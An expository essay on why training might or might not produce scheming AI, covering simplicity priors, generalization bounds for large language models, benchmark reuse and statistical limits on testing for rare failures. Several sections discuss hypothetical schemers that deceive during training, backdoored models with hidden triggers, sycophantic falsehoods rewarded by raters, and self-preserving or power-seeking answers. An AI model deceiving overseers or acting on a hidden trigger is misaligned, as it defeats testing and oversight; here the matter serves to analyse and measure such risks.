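Zack M. Davis objected that this argument would also rule out things that deep learning does well, although he shares its authors' fear of superintelligence. For example, assistants follow instructions they have never seen, even in languages that their instruction training did not cover. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, he described a video-game experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent was meant to learn to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead.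 Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this. An enormous number of strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes, but the agent learned the intended one.

The rule "go right" was a shortcut, like recognising ships by the blue water around them. The developers could correct it because they knew which situation to add to training.

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI staff member, defended the argument with the example of a tiger's coat. Tigers are bright orange, but the animals they hunt see orange poorly, so natural selection never acted on how visible the coat is to human eyes. Similarly, training might constrain the behaviour that developers check but let other features vary in ways they don't notice. He accepted that networks are biased towards simple functions, but he didn't think the bias was strong enough to remove the problem. A colleague added that a function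 that is simple for a network might look strange and complicated to people.

Davis argued that the question is whether the simplest function that fits the training data is harmful, and that we cannot answer it by counting the functions that fit. He did not claim that the bias toward simple functions makes AI safe. He compared this to a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about its probability of heads is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6.

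Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. The specification "the goal is", followed by whatever random bits come next in memory, is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness" and is compatible with a huge number of goals. For a model that can plan and deceive well enough, nearly all of these goals would lead to good behaviour in training. The preference for short descriptions might therefore favour a schemer with an arbitrary goal.

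Davis partly conceded. He had rated the essay highly for pointing out that naive goal-counting implies networks can't generalise, but he sharply lowered his rating because of Byrnes's comment. He added that he had been assuming networks favour functions that need little computation. Byrnes agreed that this preference would make deception less likely, because a deceptive model has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, but he thought the effect might be tiny.

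Byrnes also has to assume that the model is already a capable planner and deceiver. He accepts that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if this kind of scheming is unrealistic for other reasons. His short specification also needs something like a goal slot, since a random string of bits becomes a goal only if the rest of the network can use it as one. The example therefore shows that a preference for simplicity does not necessarily protect us from schemers, but not that real networks have such a slot.

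### What a hidden trigger costs

The following illustrative calculation, which does not come from any of these writers, concerns a model that behaves well until some trigger appears in its input. Every function has a weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in its description. The plain function, which always behaves well, has a description of L bits, so its weight is 2^(−L).

A triggered variant takes the same L bits, plus |t| bits to describe the trigger t and c bits for the exceptional behaviour, so its weight is 2^(−(L+|t|+c)).

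Suppose the trigger descriptions form a *prefix-free code*, which means that no description is the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on are an example. If someone tosses a fair coin to produce zeros and ones, the chance that the tosses begin with a given codeword is 2^(−|t|). At most one codeword can match any sequence of tosses, so these chances add up to at most 1. The total weight of all the triggered variants is therefore

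Σ 2^(−(L+|t|+c)) = 2^(−L) · 2^(−c) · Σ 2^(−|t|) ≤ 2^(−L) · 2^(−c),

where the sums run over all triggers. Together, the variants weigh at most 2^(−c) times as much as the plain function, however many there are. If c is 20, that is about one in a million. Arvan's endless list of dates on which a model might begin to lie would not raise the total above this limit. By Bayes' rule, tests that never contain a trigger would leave the ratio unchanged.

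The limit applies to one exceptional behaviour. If there are 1,000 harmful behaviours and each takes 20 bits to specify, the limit for all of them together rises to about one in a thousand.

It also depends on the weights halving with each extra bit. Suppose they fall more slowly, as 2^(−length/2), like the weaker preference for simplicity in the earlier seven-bit calculation. There are 2^40 triggers of exactly 40 bits. Specifying one of them reduces a function's weight by a factor of only 2^20, and the 20 bits for the exceptional behaviour reduce it by another 2^10. Together, the 2^40 variants weigh 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much as the plain function, so the number of possible triggers matters a great deal in this case.

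Nobody knows c for a real network, because it depends on what is simple for that network's architecture and training method. Belrose and Pope expect c to be large, because training tends to produce functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, and a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue. But a language model has already learned from text what lies, tests and passwords are, so a rule that combines these ideas may need few extra bits.

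The description of a schemer of the kind Byrnes describes might not need a separate exception, because its good behaviour in training and its later bad behaviour would both follow from one goal and a general ability to plan. If the schemer's full description were ten bits shorter than an honest model's, the schemer would have 1,024 times the weight.

Training can also reward the exception. Suppose the people who rate a model's answers prefer flattering falsehoods on one subject. A function that gives such answers on that subject then fits the training signal better than one that is always truthful. If it is twice as likely as the truthful function to produce the preferred answer in each of 20 independent examples, its likelihood is 2^20 times as high, which offsets a 20-bit penalty.

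## Error bounds that hold for networks with billions of parameters

The calculation about hidden triggers used the weight 2^(−length) as a guess about which functions training favours. Learning theorists use the same kind of weight to prove bounds on expected error, and these bounds hold even if the guess is wrong. They depend on how briefly someone can describe the function a network learned, rather than on how many functions it could represent. Researchers have now computed informative bounds of this kind for language models with billions of parameters.

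### A separate margin for each function

The counting bound used the same margin between measured and expected error for every function in the class. A small change to the proof gives each function its own margin.

Take one function h, fixed before anyone draws the n training examples. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its expected error exceeds its training error by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Suppose we accept a total probability δ of being wrong about any function at all. Counting divides δ equally among the functions. We can instead choose a weight P(h) for each function, with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow h a failure probability of δ·P(h). Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to δ·P(h) and solving for t gives the margin for h. The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1−δ, for all functions at once,

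expected error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Wilson calls this the countable hypothesis bound because it covers any class whose members can be listed, even if the list is infinite. If all |H| functions have equal weight, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H|, so the bound again depends on the number of functions.

The weights form a prior over functions. Wilson points out that this prior need not contain the true function or have any connection with how the network was trained. The bound still holds with a poor prior, but the margin is wider. The margin grows slowly as a function's prior weight shrinks. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, it is 0.3 percentage points for a function with a prior weight of one in a million, and 3.4 points for one with a weight of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

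However, the prior must be fixed before anyone sees the data. Someone who chose it after training could put all its weight on the learned function. The margin would then be 0.12 points even for a network that had only memorised its examples, and the bound would be false.

### From file size to error

The prefix-free codes from the trigger calculation give a convenient prior, because their weights add up to at most 1. A function h described in ℓ bits can have P(h) = 2^(−ℓ), so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69ℓ. A compressed computer file can serve as the description. Ordinary files are not prefix-free, but making an 80,000-bit file prefix-free adds only about 33 bits.

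Wilson's recipe is to train a network by any method, measure its training error and the size of the stored file, and put both into the formula. If compression changes the network's outputs, the training error must be measured on the compressed version. The network's design and the decompression program don't count towards the size if they were fixed beforehand.

| Size of the file | Bits | Margin with a million examples |
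|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobyte | 8,000 | 5.3 points |
| 10 kilobytes | 80,000 | 17 points |
| 100 kilobytes | 800,000 | 53 points |
| 10 million parameters of 32 bits each | 320,000,000 | 1,050 points |

The last margin is 1,050 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous. The margin reaches 100 points when the compressed file has about 2.9 bits per training example, so this formula gives no guarantee for a network that can't be compressed below that size.

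Bounds based on file size can separate a network that recognises ships from one that has memorised random labels, which bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity could not do. Random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images contain about 166,000 bits, and no code chosen in advance can describe most such labellings in a much shorter file. With 50,000 examples, a file of 166,000 bits gives a margin of 107 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. If the labels follow a pattern, a shorter file may be enough.

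### PAC-Bayes

A file has to record one exact setting of the parameters, although many nearby settings may work equally well. The PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") take advantage of this. They apply to a network drawn at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the training data. The description length is replaced by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over functions h drawn from Q. With probability at least 1−δ, for every Q at once,

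average expected error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

Suppose a network has 10,000 parameters of eight bits each, or 80,000 bits in total, and its training error hardly changes when the last four bits of every parameter are randomized. Let Q give equal probability to all 2^40,000 networks that differ only in those bits. Each has a probability of 2^(−40,000) under Q and 2^(−80,000) under the prior, so the divergence is 40,000·ln 2, half the divergence for the exact file. With a million examples, the margin falls from 17 to 12 points. The guarantee now applies to the average error of these networks, and a particular one could be worse.

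In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to compute non-vacuous bounds for networks with random weights and many more parameters than training examples. In work that first appeared in 2023, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues applied compression bounds to language models, treating each document as one example. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (2025) that this was difficult because modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. The models had to be compressed more than a hundredfold, which severely hurt their performance. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues therefore began treating each token as an example.

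### A bound for each token

Researchers usually judge language models by their *loss*, not their error rate. The loss on a token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that guesses uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 11 nats. A loss of 2 nats means the model gave the right token a probability of about 13.5 per cent.

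Finzi and colleagues keep the contexts in the training text as they are and imagine redrawing each token from the true distribution of continuations after its context. They bound the difference between the average loss on the redrawn tokens and the average loss on the actual ones. The proof works even though neighbouring tokens are not independent. For a fixed model, the difference between each token's loss and its expected loss given the preceding text has an average of zero, whatever that text was. The sum of these differences is a martingale, and for a long text the average difference per token is very probably close to zero.

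The bound applies to a modified copy of the trained model. Finzi and colleagues first *quantise* the model, which means storing each parameter in only a few bits. They then mix its predictions with a small share of uniform guessing so that no single loss can be enormous. With high probability,

expected loss of the copy ≤ training loss + C·ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap.

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token beyond what the model's own probabilities predict. C is the size of the compressed model in nats, divided by the number of training tokens. For a model with N parameters of b bits each, trained on D tokens, C is b·ln 2·N/D plus a negligible term.

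The ratio N/D need not grow with the model, because the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing power comes from about 20 training tokens per parameter at any model size. Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with 20 tokens per parameter, three bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, which makes C about 1/9.

| Term | Source of the term | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| C·ln V | Size of the model, times the loss from random guessing | 1.22 |
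| Σ√C | Variation in the loss | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | Mixing with uniform guesses | 0.47 |
| Quantisation gap | Storing parameters less precisely | 0.10 |
| Total | | about 1.8 |

With a training loss of about 2 nats, the expected loss of the copy is at most about 3.8 nats. That corresponds to a probability of about 2 per cent for the right token, compared with 0.002 per cent from random guessing. The bound is far from vacuous, but it allows a loss almost twice the training loss.

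The 2024 bound by Lotfi and colleagues grew with √C, and its main term would be about 2.6 nats in this case. That proof allowed for every loss to vary across its whole range. Finzi and colleagues measure how much the losses vary. Because the variation is small, the main term can grow with C, which is smaller than √C when C is small.

They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data. They used a checkpoint of each model saved after about 20 training tokens per parameter, and quantised the parameters to four bits. They left out the largest model because it did not quantise properly. Across the remaining models, the bound improved with size, roughly tracking the training loss. The variation Σ fell towards a floor of about 0.27, and the quantisation gap shrank. The two largest terms, C·ln V and √(2C), stayed the same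 because the number of bits per parameter and the ratio N/D were fixed.

Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which makes C smaller. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. If three bits per parameter were enough for such a model, the terms other than the quantisation gap would add up to about 0.07 nats. The equal-weight bound was vacuous for the same number of documents. Finzi and colleagues did not test a model trained for so long, and such a model might have a larger quantisation gap.

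### How much information the weights take from the data

The number of bits used to store a network may exaggerate how much it has learned. Before training, a design and a random seed are enough to describe even a huge network. Everything else in the weights comes from the data, and Finzi and colleagues estimate how much information that is.

Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical untrained networks and the same training program. The sender transmits the training text one token at a time, using the network's current predictions as a code, so a token with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Both then train their networks on that token before moving to the next. At the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained network. If the receiver had started with the trained network, the text would have taken fewer bits, because the predictions would have been good throughout.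 The difference in bits equals the area between the training loss curve and its final level, and it estimates how much information the network took from the text. This estimate does not depend on the number of parameters.

Loss curves tend to fall steeply at first and then flatten, so later tokens add less and less to this area. According to the usual formula for such curves, the information grows as D^0.63. A network trained on 100 times as much text would therefore take in about 18 times as much information, or roughly a fifth as much per token. In the curves measured for Pythia, the information grew similarly, as N^0.5, give or take 0.1 in the exponent. If the trend continues, C falls as models grow, and the guarantee tightens even though the number of parameters per token stays the same.

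For the Pythia models, this estimate was larger than the plain count of four bits per parameter, so it gave a weaker bound. It becomes smaller than that count only at 20 to 30 billion parameters, beyond the sizes that Finzi and colleagues measured. The estimate also assumes that the trained network's predictions give about the shortest possible encoding of the text. If a shorter encoding exists, the network may contain more information than estimated. The argument also starts from the shape of the loss curve, which nobody has fully explained.

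### Fine-tuning with about a kilobyte

If a developer slightly changes an existing model, only the change needs describing. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a method that developers rely on to improve reasoning. In this method, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

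The bound depends only on the final model, so the search for that model can use any number of parameters. Zhu and colleagues first trained a "teacher", a version of the model Qwen3.5-4B with a large update, and then trained a "student" to imitate it. The student's update had very few adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. It was on average about 15,000 times more compressible than the teacher's update, and the student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy. Training the small update without a teacher lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15 per cent on average.

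Randomness in a language model's choice of words adds a second source of error. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers as part of the input, so the answer is a fixed function of the question and those numbers. They then average over 64 answers to each sampled question, which makes this error negligible.

The bounds cover four domains (mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries), with between about 440,000 and 2.5 million training problems in each. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 per cent above the original model's accuracy and within 6 to 11 per cent of the student's measured accuracy. In the three domains with the fewest problems, the description of the update lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 7 to 8 points. By the formula, that corresponds to an update of about a kilobyte to a model with 4 billion parameters.

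These bounds are much tighter than those for training from scratch because the original model counts as part of the prior. The original model must therefore be independent of the fine-tuning problems. If it was trained on some of these public problems, the prior was not fixed before the data, and the proof does not apply as it stands.

### The copy and the original

Zhu and colleagues' guarantee covers the student, not the more capable teacher, and Finzi and colleagues' covers a quantised copy that mixes in random guesses. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that nobody generally controls how such a copy relates to the original, so a tight bound for the copy need not be very informative about the original.

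Their own bound for unmodified networks is hard to accept as stated. With their simplest way of dividing the inputs into regions, it adds 36.65 percentage points to the training error of each of the 30 image networks they list. A lookup table that memorised the training images and gave wrong answers for all other images would have no training error, so the bound would put its expected error below 37 per cent. Its true expected error would be close to 100 per cent.

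Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, answer the objection by measuring how often the copy and the original disagree. If the original gives a wrong answer, either the copy is wrong too or the two disagree. The original's expected error is therefore at most the copy's expected error plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement requires new, unlabelled inputs from the same distribution. Bazinet and colleagues applied this method to two image classifiers, with 99 per cent confidence in each bound.

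| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network's test error | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Bound through a compressed copy | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Bound through a PAC-Bayes copy | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Bound through a copy trained on a random part of the data | 1.8% | 17.4% |

For CIFAR-10, the compressed copy's own error was bounded at 20 per cent, and its disagreement with the original added about 15 percentage points. The best results came from copies trained on a random part of the training data and tested on the rest, so their guarantees were held-out tests. Even the guarantees for the compressed copies were close to held-out tests. Bazinet and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 copy on half the data in the ordinary way, then used the other half for a small update and for the bound. The update took up about 30 bytes and improved the network only marginally, if at all,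 so most of the certainty came from data that the main training had not used.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) derives an error bound by counting the possible sets of features a model uses instead of its possible parameter settings. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal signals as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. For Gemma-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, the bound is 13.60 bits per token, compared with 17.97 for random guessing. But Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compute it on 70,000 held-out passages, and they acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the model would give a tighter bound, with a margin of less than 0.1 bits. They argue that their version helps to explain why the model generalises, because it ties the bound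 to sparse features. Yet 16,001 of the 16,384 available features were in use, so leaving features out does little to tighten the bound.

### Do these bounds justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the maxim of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts. The countable hypothesis bound seems to prove it, since the bound allows only a small gap between training error and true error for functions with short descriptions. Wilson combines a flexible class of functions with a soft preference for simpler ones, and calls this a provably useful recipe for good performance.

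However, the proof holds for any code. Someone could choose a code in which "all emeralds are grue" takes one bit and "all emeralds are green" takes a thousand, and the inequality would still be true. The proof works because only a few functions can have short descriptions in any one code. If a function from a short list written down in advance fits a large sample, the fit is unlikely to be luck, however strange the functions on the list are.

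The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argues that learning theory supports a preference for simplicity, but only as a means to an end. A simpler class of functions gives a learner a better guarantee of ending up close to the best function in that class. That guarantee is little use if every function in the class is bad, so what we already know about the problem has to limit how simple a class we choose.

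A network can have a low error even when its bound is loose. The original CIFAR-10 network had no tight bound of its own, but it made fewer than half as many mistakes as its compressed copy, which had a tight bound and a test error of 15 per cent.

The mathematics therefore limits the expected error of a network that has a short description and fits its data, but it does not show whether simple functions are likely to be true. How far networks trained on photographs and text can be compressed depends on the data and the training, and networks that have memorised random labels cannot be compressed as far.

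### Average loss and conduct

Even a perfect bound on next-token loss would leave most questions about a model's behavior unanswered. A low loss means that the model predicts text well, and text contains lies and threats as well as honest answers. Finzi and colleagues note that bounding the quality of what a model writes may matter more than bounding its loss on natural text. Their guarantee also covers only contexts from the training data, while a deployed model continues text that it has partly written itself. Zhu and colleagues bound the share of correct answers, which is closer to a measure of behavior, but only for problems drawn from the same distribution as the training problems.

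Rare errors can also go undetected in an average. In the worked case from Finzi and colleagues, mixing in uniform guesses keeps the loss on any one token below about 13 nats. If a model reached that maximum loss on one token in ten million, its average loss would rise by about a millionth of a nat, far less than the 1.8-nat margin in that case.

A hidden trigger barely changes these bounds. Suppose the classifier with an 80,000-bit file also has an exception that needs 40 bits for its trigger and 20 for the harmful behaviour. If the trigger never occurs among the million training examples, the training error stays the same, and the margin rises from 16.65 to 16.66 percentage points.

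## Testing one finished model, and the problem of rare failures

Someone who tests a finished model on fresh inputs can leave out the term for the length of its description, because nobody chose the model to fit those inputs. If one person tosses a coin ten times, the chance of ten heads is one in 1,024. If 1,000 people do so, the chance that at least one gets ten heads is about 62 per cent. Similarly, a learner that searches a large function class may find a function that fits its training data by luck. Testing a finished model is like watching one person toss the coin, so the margin for 10,000 test inputs stays at Hoeffding's 1.4 percentage points, however large the class.

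### Choosing the best of many models

Developers often test several models and keep the best one. If they fixed all k models before drawing the test inputs, the margin for a class of k functions applies, which is √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 test inputs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 points for the best of 1,000 models and 3.0 points for the best of a million. The developer can bring the margin back to 1.4 points by testing the selected model on 10,000 new inputs.

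This formula doesn't apply when a developer designs each new model after seeing how the earlier ones scored on the same test. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and an analyst submits 1,000 classifiers, each of which gives a fixed but random answer to every possible question. The analyst reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below 50 per cent, then combines them all by majority vote. The combination will score about 60 per cent on the test, although it is no better than a coin toss on new questions. Its test score is higher because each classifier's score contains a little information about the correct answers, and the vote combines that information.

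The selection formula gives a much larger margin here when k counts every classifier the analyst could have ended up with. The final classifier depends on whether each of the 1,000 submissions scored above one half, so k = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and the margin is 18.7 points. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives the general result that the guarantee for this kind of reuse is exponentially worse in the number of models tested than the guarantee for models fixed in advance.

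One remedy is to limit how much each score reveals about the test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes Thresholdout, a mechanism that adds random noise to its answers. In one experiment, an analyst used the same test set to select promising variables and then to judge the finished classifier. The score was misleadingly high when the analyst used the test set directly, but not with Thresholdout.

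### What happened to heavily used benchmarks

Researchers have reused some public test sets for years. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that hundreds of published results use the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, and that unpublished trials probably add thousands more queries. In theory, this much reuse could have made the scores meaningless.

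In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They took images from the same sources and copied the original selection and labelling procedures as closely as they could. They then tested models published over a decade on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

| Model | Original test | New test |
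|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, an older ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10, random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, best model on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every model did worse on the new images, and the drops were too large to be chance, since the sampling error for 10,000 images is at most about one point. But the ranking of the models hardly changed. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. This is evidence against reuse of the old test as the cause of the drop, because reuse should have hurt later models most, as their designers had the most opportunity to tune them to that test.

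Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, accuracies almost exactly matched those on the original ImageNet images. The old scores were therefore sound measurements for the old distribution, but even a careful attempt to resample that distribution produced a different one.

Other replications also found little harm from reuse. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites a new test set for MNIST that showed no overfitting to the old one. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study that found little evidence of substantial overfitting in about a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website for prediction competitions, where the organisers had fresh test data from the same distribution. Reuse may do little harm partly because models resemble each other. If 1,000 models make mostly the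 same mistakes, luck inflates the best score much less than it would among 1,000 unrelated models. A large number of possible labels also makes it harder to overfit to the test set.

A language model's training data may contain the test questions, in which case the test is no longer held out. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' scores on GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems, with their scores on newly written problems of similar difficulty. Scores fell by up to 8 per cent on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate the GSM8k questions word for word, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the questions. The leading models of the time showed minimal signs of overfitting.

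Public rankings can also hide how many models a developer tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) use the example of Meta, which tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release. They calculate that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar the related variants are.

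Hidden selection mattered for few of the audited claims, because most had too little evidence behind them even without it. On another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, the difference between each model and the one directly below it was too small in 391 of 394 cases to establish that the higher model was better, even assuming no selection.

### The rule of three

An average error rate is enough for choosing between two image classifiers. When a model might give someone instructions for making a nerve agent, the tester wants to see no failures at all, and needs to know how much a test without failures proves about the model.

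Suppose the model fails each independent test with probability p. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1−p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. If p were above 3/n, this chance would be below e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. After n tests without a failure, the tester can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

After 10,000 tests with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. This is much tighter than Hoeffding's margin of 1.4 percentage points, which must also hold for models that fail often, whose scores vary more from sample to sample. A widely used product could still fail many times within this limit.

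| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per day at that limit, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The limit is an upper bound, and a model that passes all its tests may never fail. But a developer can't count on a model passing them all. If the true rate is exactly one in ten million, 30 million tests will produce at least one failure 95 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing them all, the model needs a true rate below about one in 585 million. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47 million tests in total to establish the same limit.

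Somebody or something also has to judge 30 million outputs. If the grader overlooks half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

A service with a billion uses a day reaches 30 million uses in about 43 minutes. Ordinary use therefore supplies evidence much faster than most testing could, but a failure found this way may already have harmed people.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Reliability engineers worked out these limits decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aircraft system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than 10⁻⁹. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

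They also asked whether engineers could extrapolate from how a program improves as its bugs are removed. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard. Testing ten inputs a second, they would need about 340,000 years to find the last one.

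Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system receives one input a day but can process ten a second in a test, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Developers of language models can do this to some extent by running many copies at once. But to have the same number of failures per day, a model used a billion times a day must have a far lower failure rate per use than one used a thousand times a day.

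Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem through Bayes' rule. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the probability that it also gets through the next t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of another t₀ hours without failure is therefore one half. If we count uses instead of hours, a model that has passed 10,000 tests has about one chance in 100,000 of getting through a billion uses without a failure.

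An observer may have good reasons for confidence before the test. In a simple case of their formula, this confidence counts as b hours of clean running before the test starts. After t₀ clean hours of testing, the probability that the program runs another t hours without failing is then (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t). Someone who initially gives the program even odds of lasting a million hours has b = 1,000,000. After 1,000 clean hours, the even-odds point moves to 1,001,000 hours, so almost all of the final confidence predates the test.

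Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify so much prior confidence. They considered the track record of the method that produced the program. If a method has succeeded in all n of its uses, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes, the next program still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. They also considered mathematical proofs, but a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

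In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

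In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher who had reworked the problem objects that this calculation considers only a car's mileage. Nobody would build such a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence in it before it is driven. But the researcher adds that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that the confidence justified after a period of safe driving depends heavily on the confidence justified before it.

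### Forecasting from the most failure-prone queries

Counting failures wastes information about how likely each query is to cause one. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a query that produced a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one on another attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate a query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that it produces a given bad behaviour. They do this by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating the probability the model assigns to one particular harmful text.

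Their method then uses only the ten highest elicitation probabilities. With 1,000 test queries, the highest stands for the worst query in 1,000, the second highest for the worst in 500, and the tenth for the worst in 100. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability of the worst query in n, they assume that −ln(−ln Q(n)) increases linearly with ln n. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests this relationship under fairly general conditions. They fit a line to the ten points and extend it to larger n.

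For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. If each probability is written as 10^-k, the fitted line makes k shrink by a third with every tenfold increase in n, here from 6 to 4. The forecast probability is then about one in 460 for the worst query in 10,000, one in 60 for the worst in 100,000 and one in 15 for the worst in a million. A developer could therefore expect serious failures in wide use even though no test query was likely to cause one.

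Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 per cent of the time. The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so those that missed by more than a factor of ten must often have missed by a factor of thousands.

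They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, given 100,000 different sets of instructions. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 on questions where no test instruction had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is where a developer most needs a forecast.

The extrapolations covered at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running about that many. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they have not shown that it does. Their test queries and later queries also came from the same distribution, while a real attacker would adapt to the model. The method can only extrapolate a trend already visible in the test queries. If a model misbehaves only when a particular password appears, its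 elicitation probabilities on queries without the password may contain no sign of this.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

A tester can also use *importance sampling*, which means testing more often where failures are likely and then correcting the estimate for the skewed sample. Suppose a certain word appears in one prompt in a million, and a model fails on a fifth of the prompts that contain it and on no others. The failure rate is then one in five million, so a tester who draws ordinary prompts would need about five million of them, on average, to see one failure. If the tester instead puts the word into 500 of 1,000 prompts, about 100 will fail. The word is 500,000 times as common in these prompts as in ordinary ones, so each failure counts as only 1/500,000 of a failure. The estimate is therefore 100/500,000 failures in 1,000 prompts, which is again one in five million.

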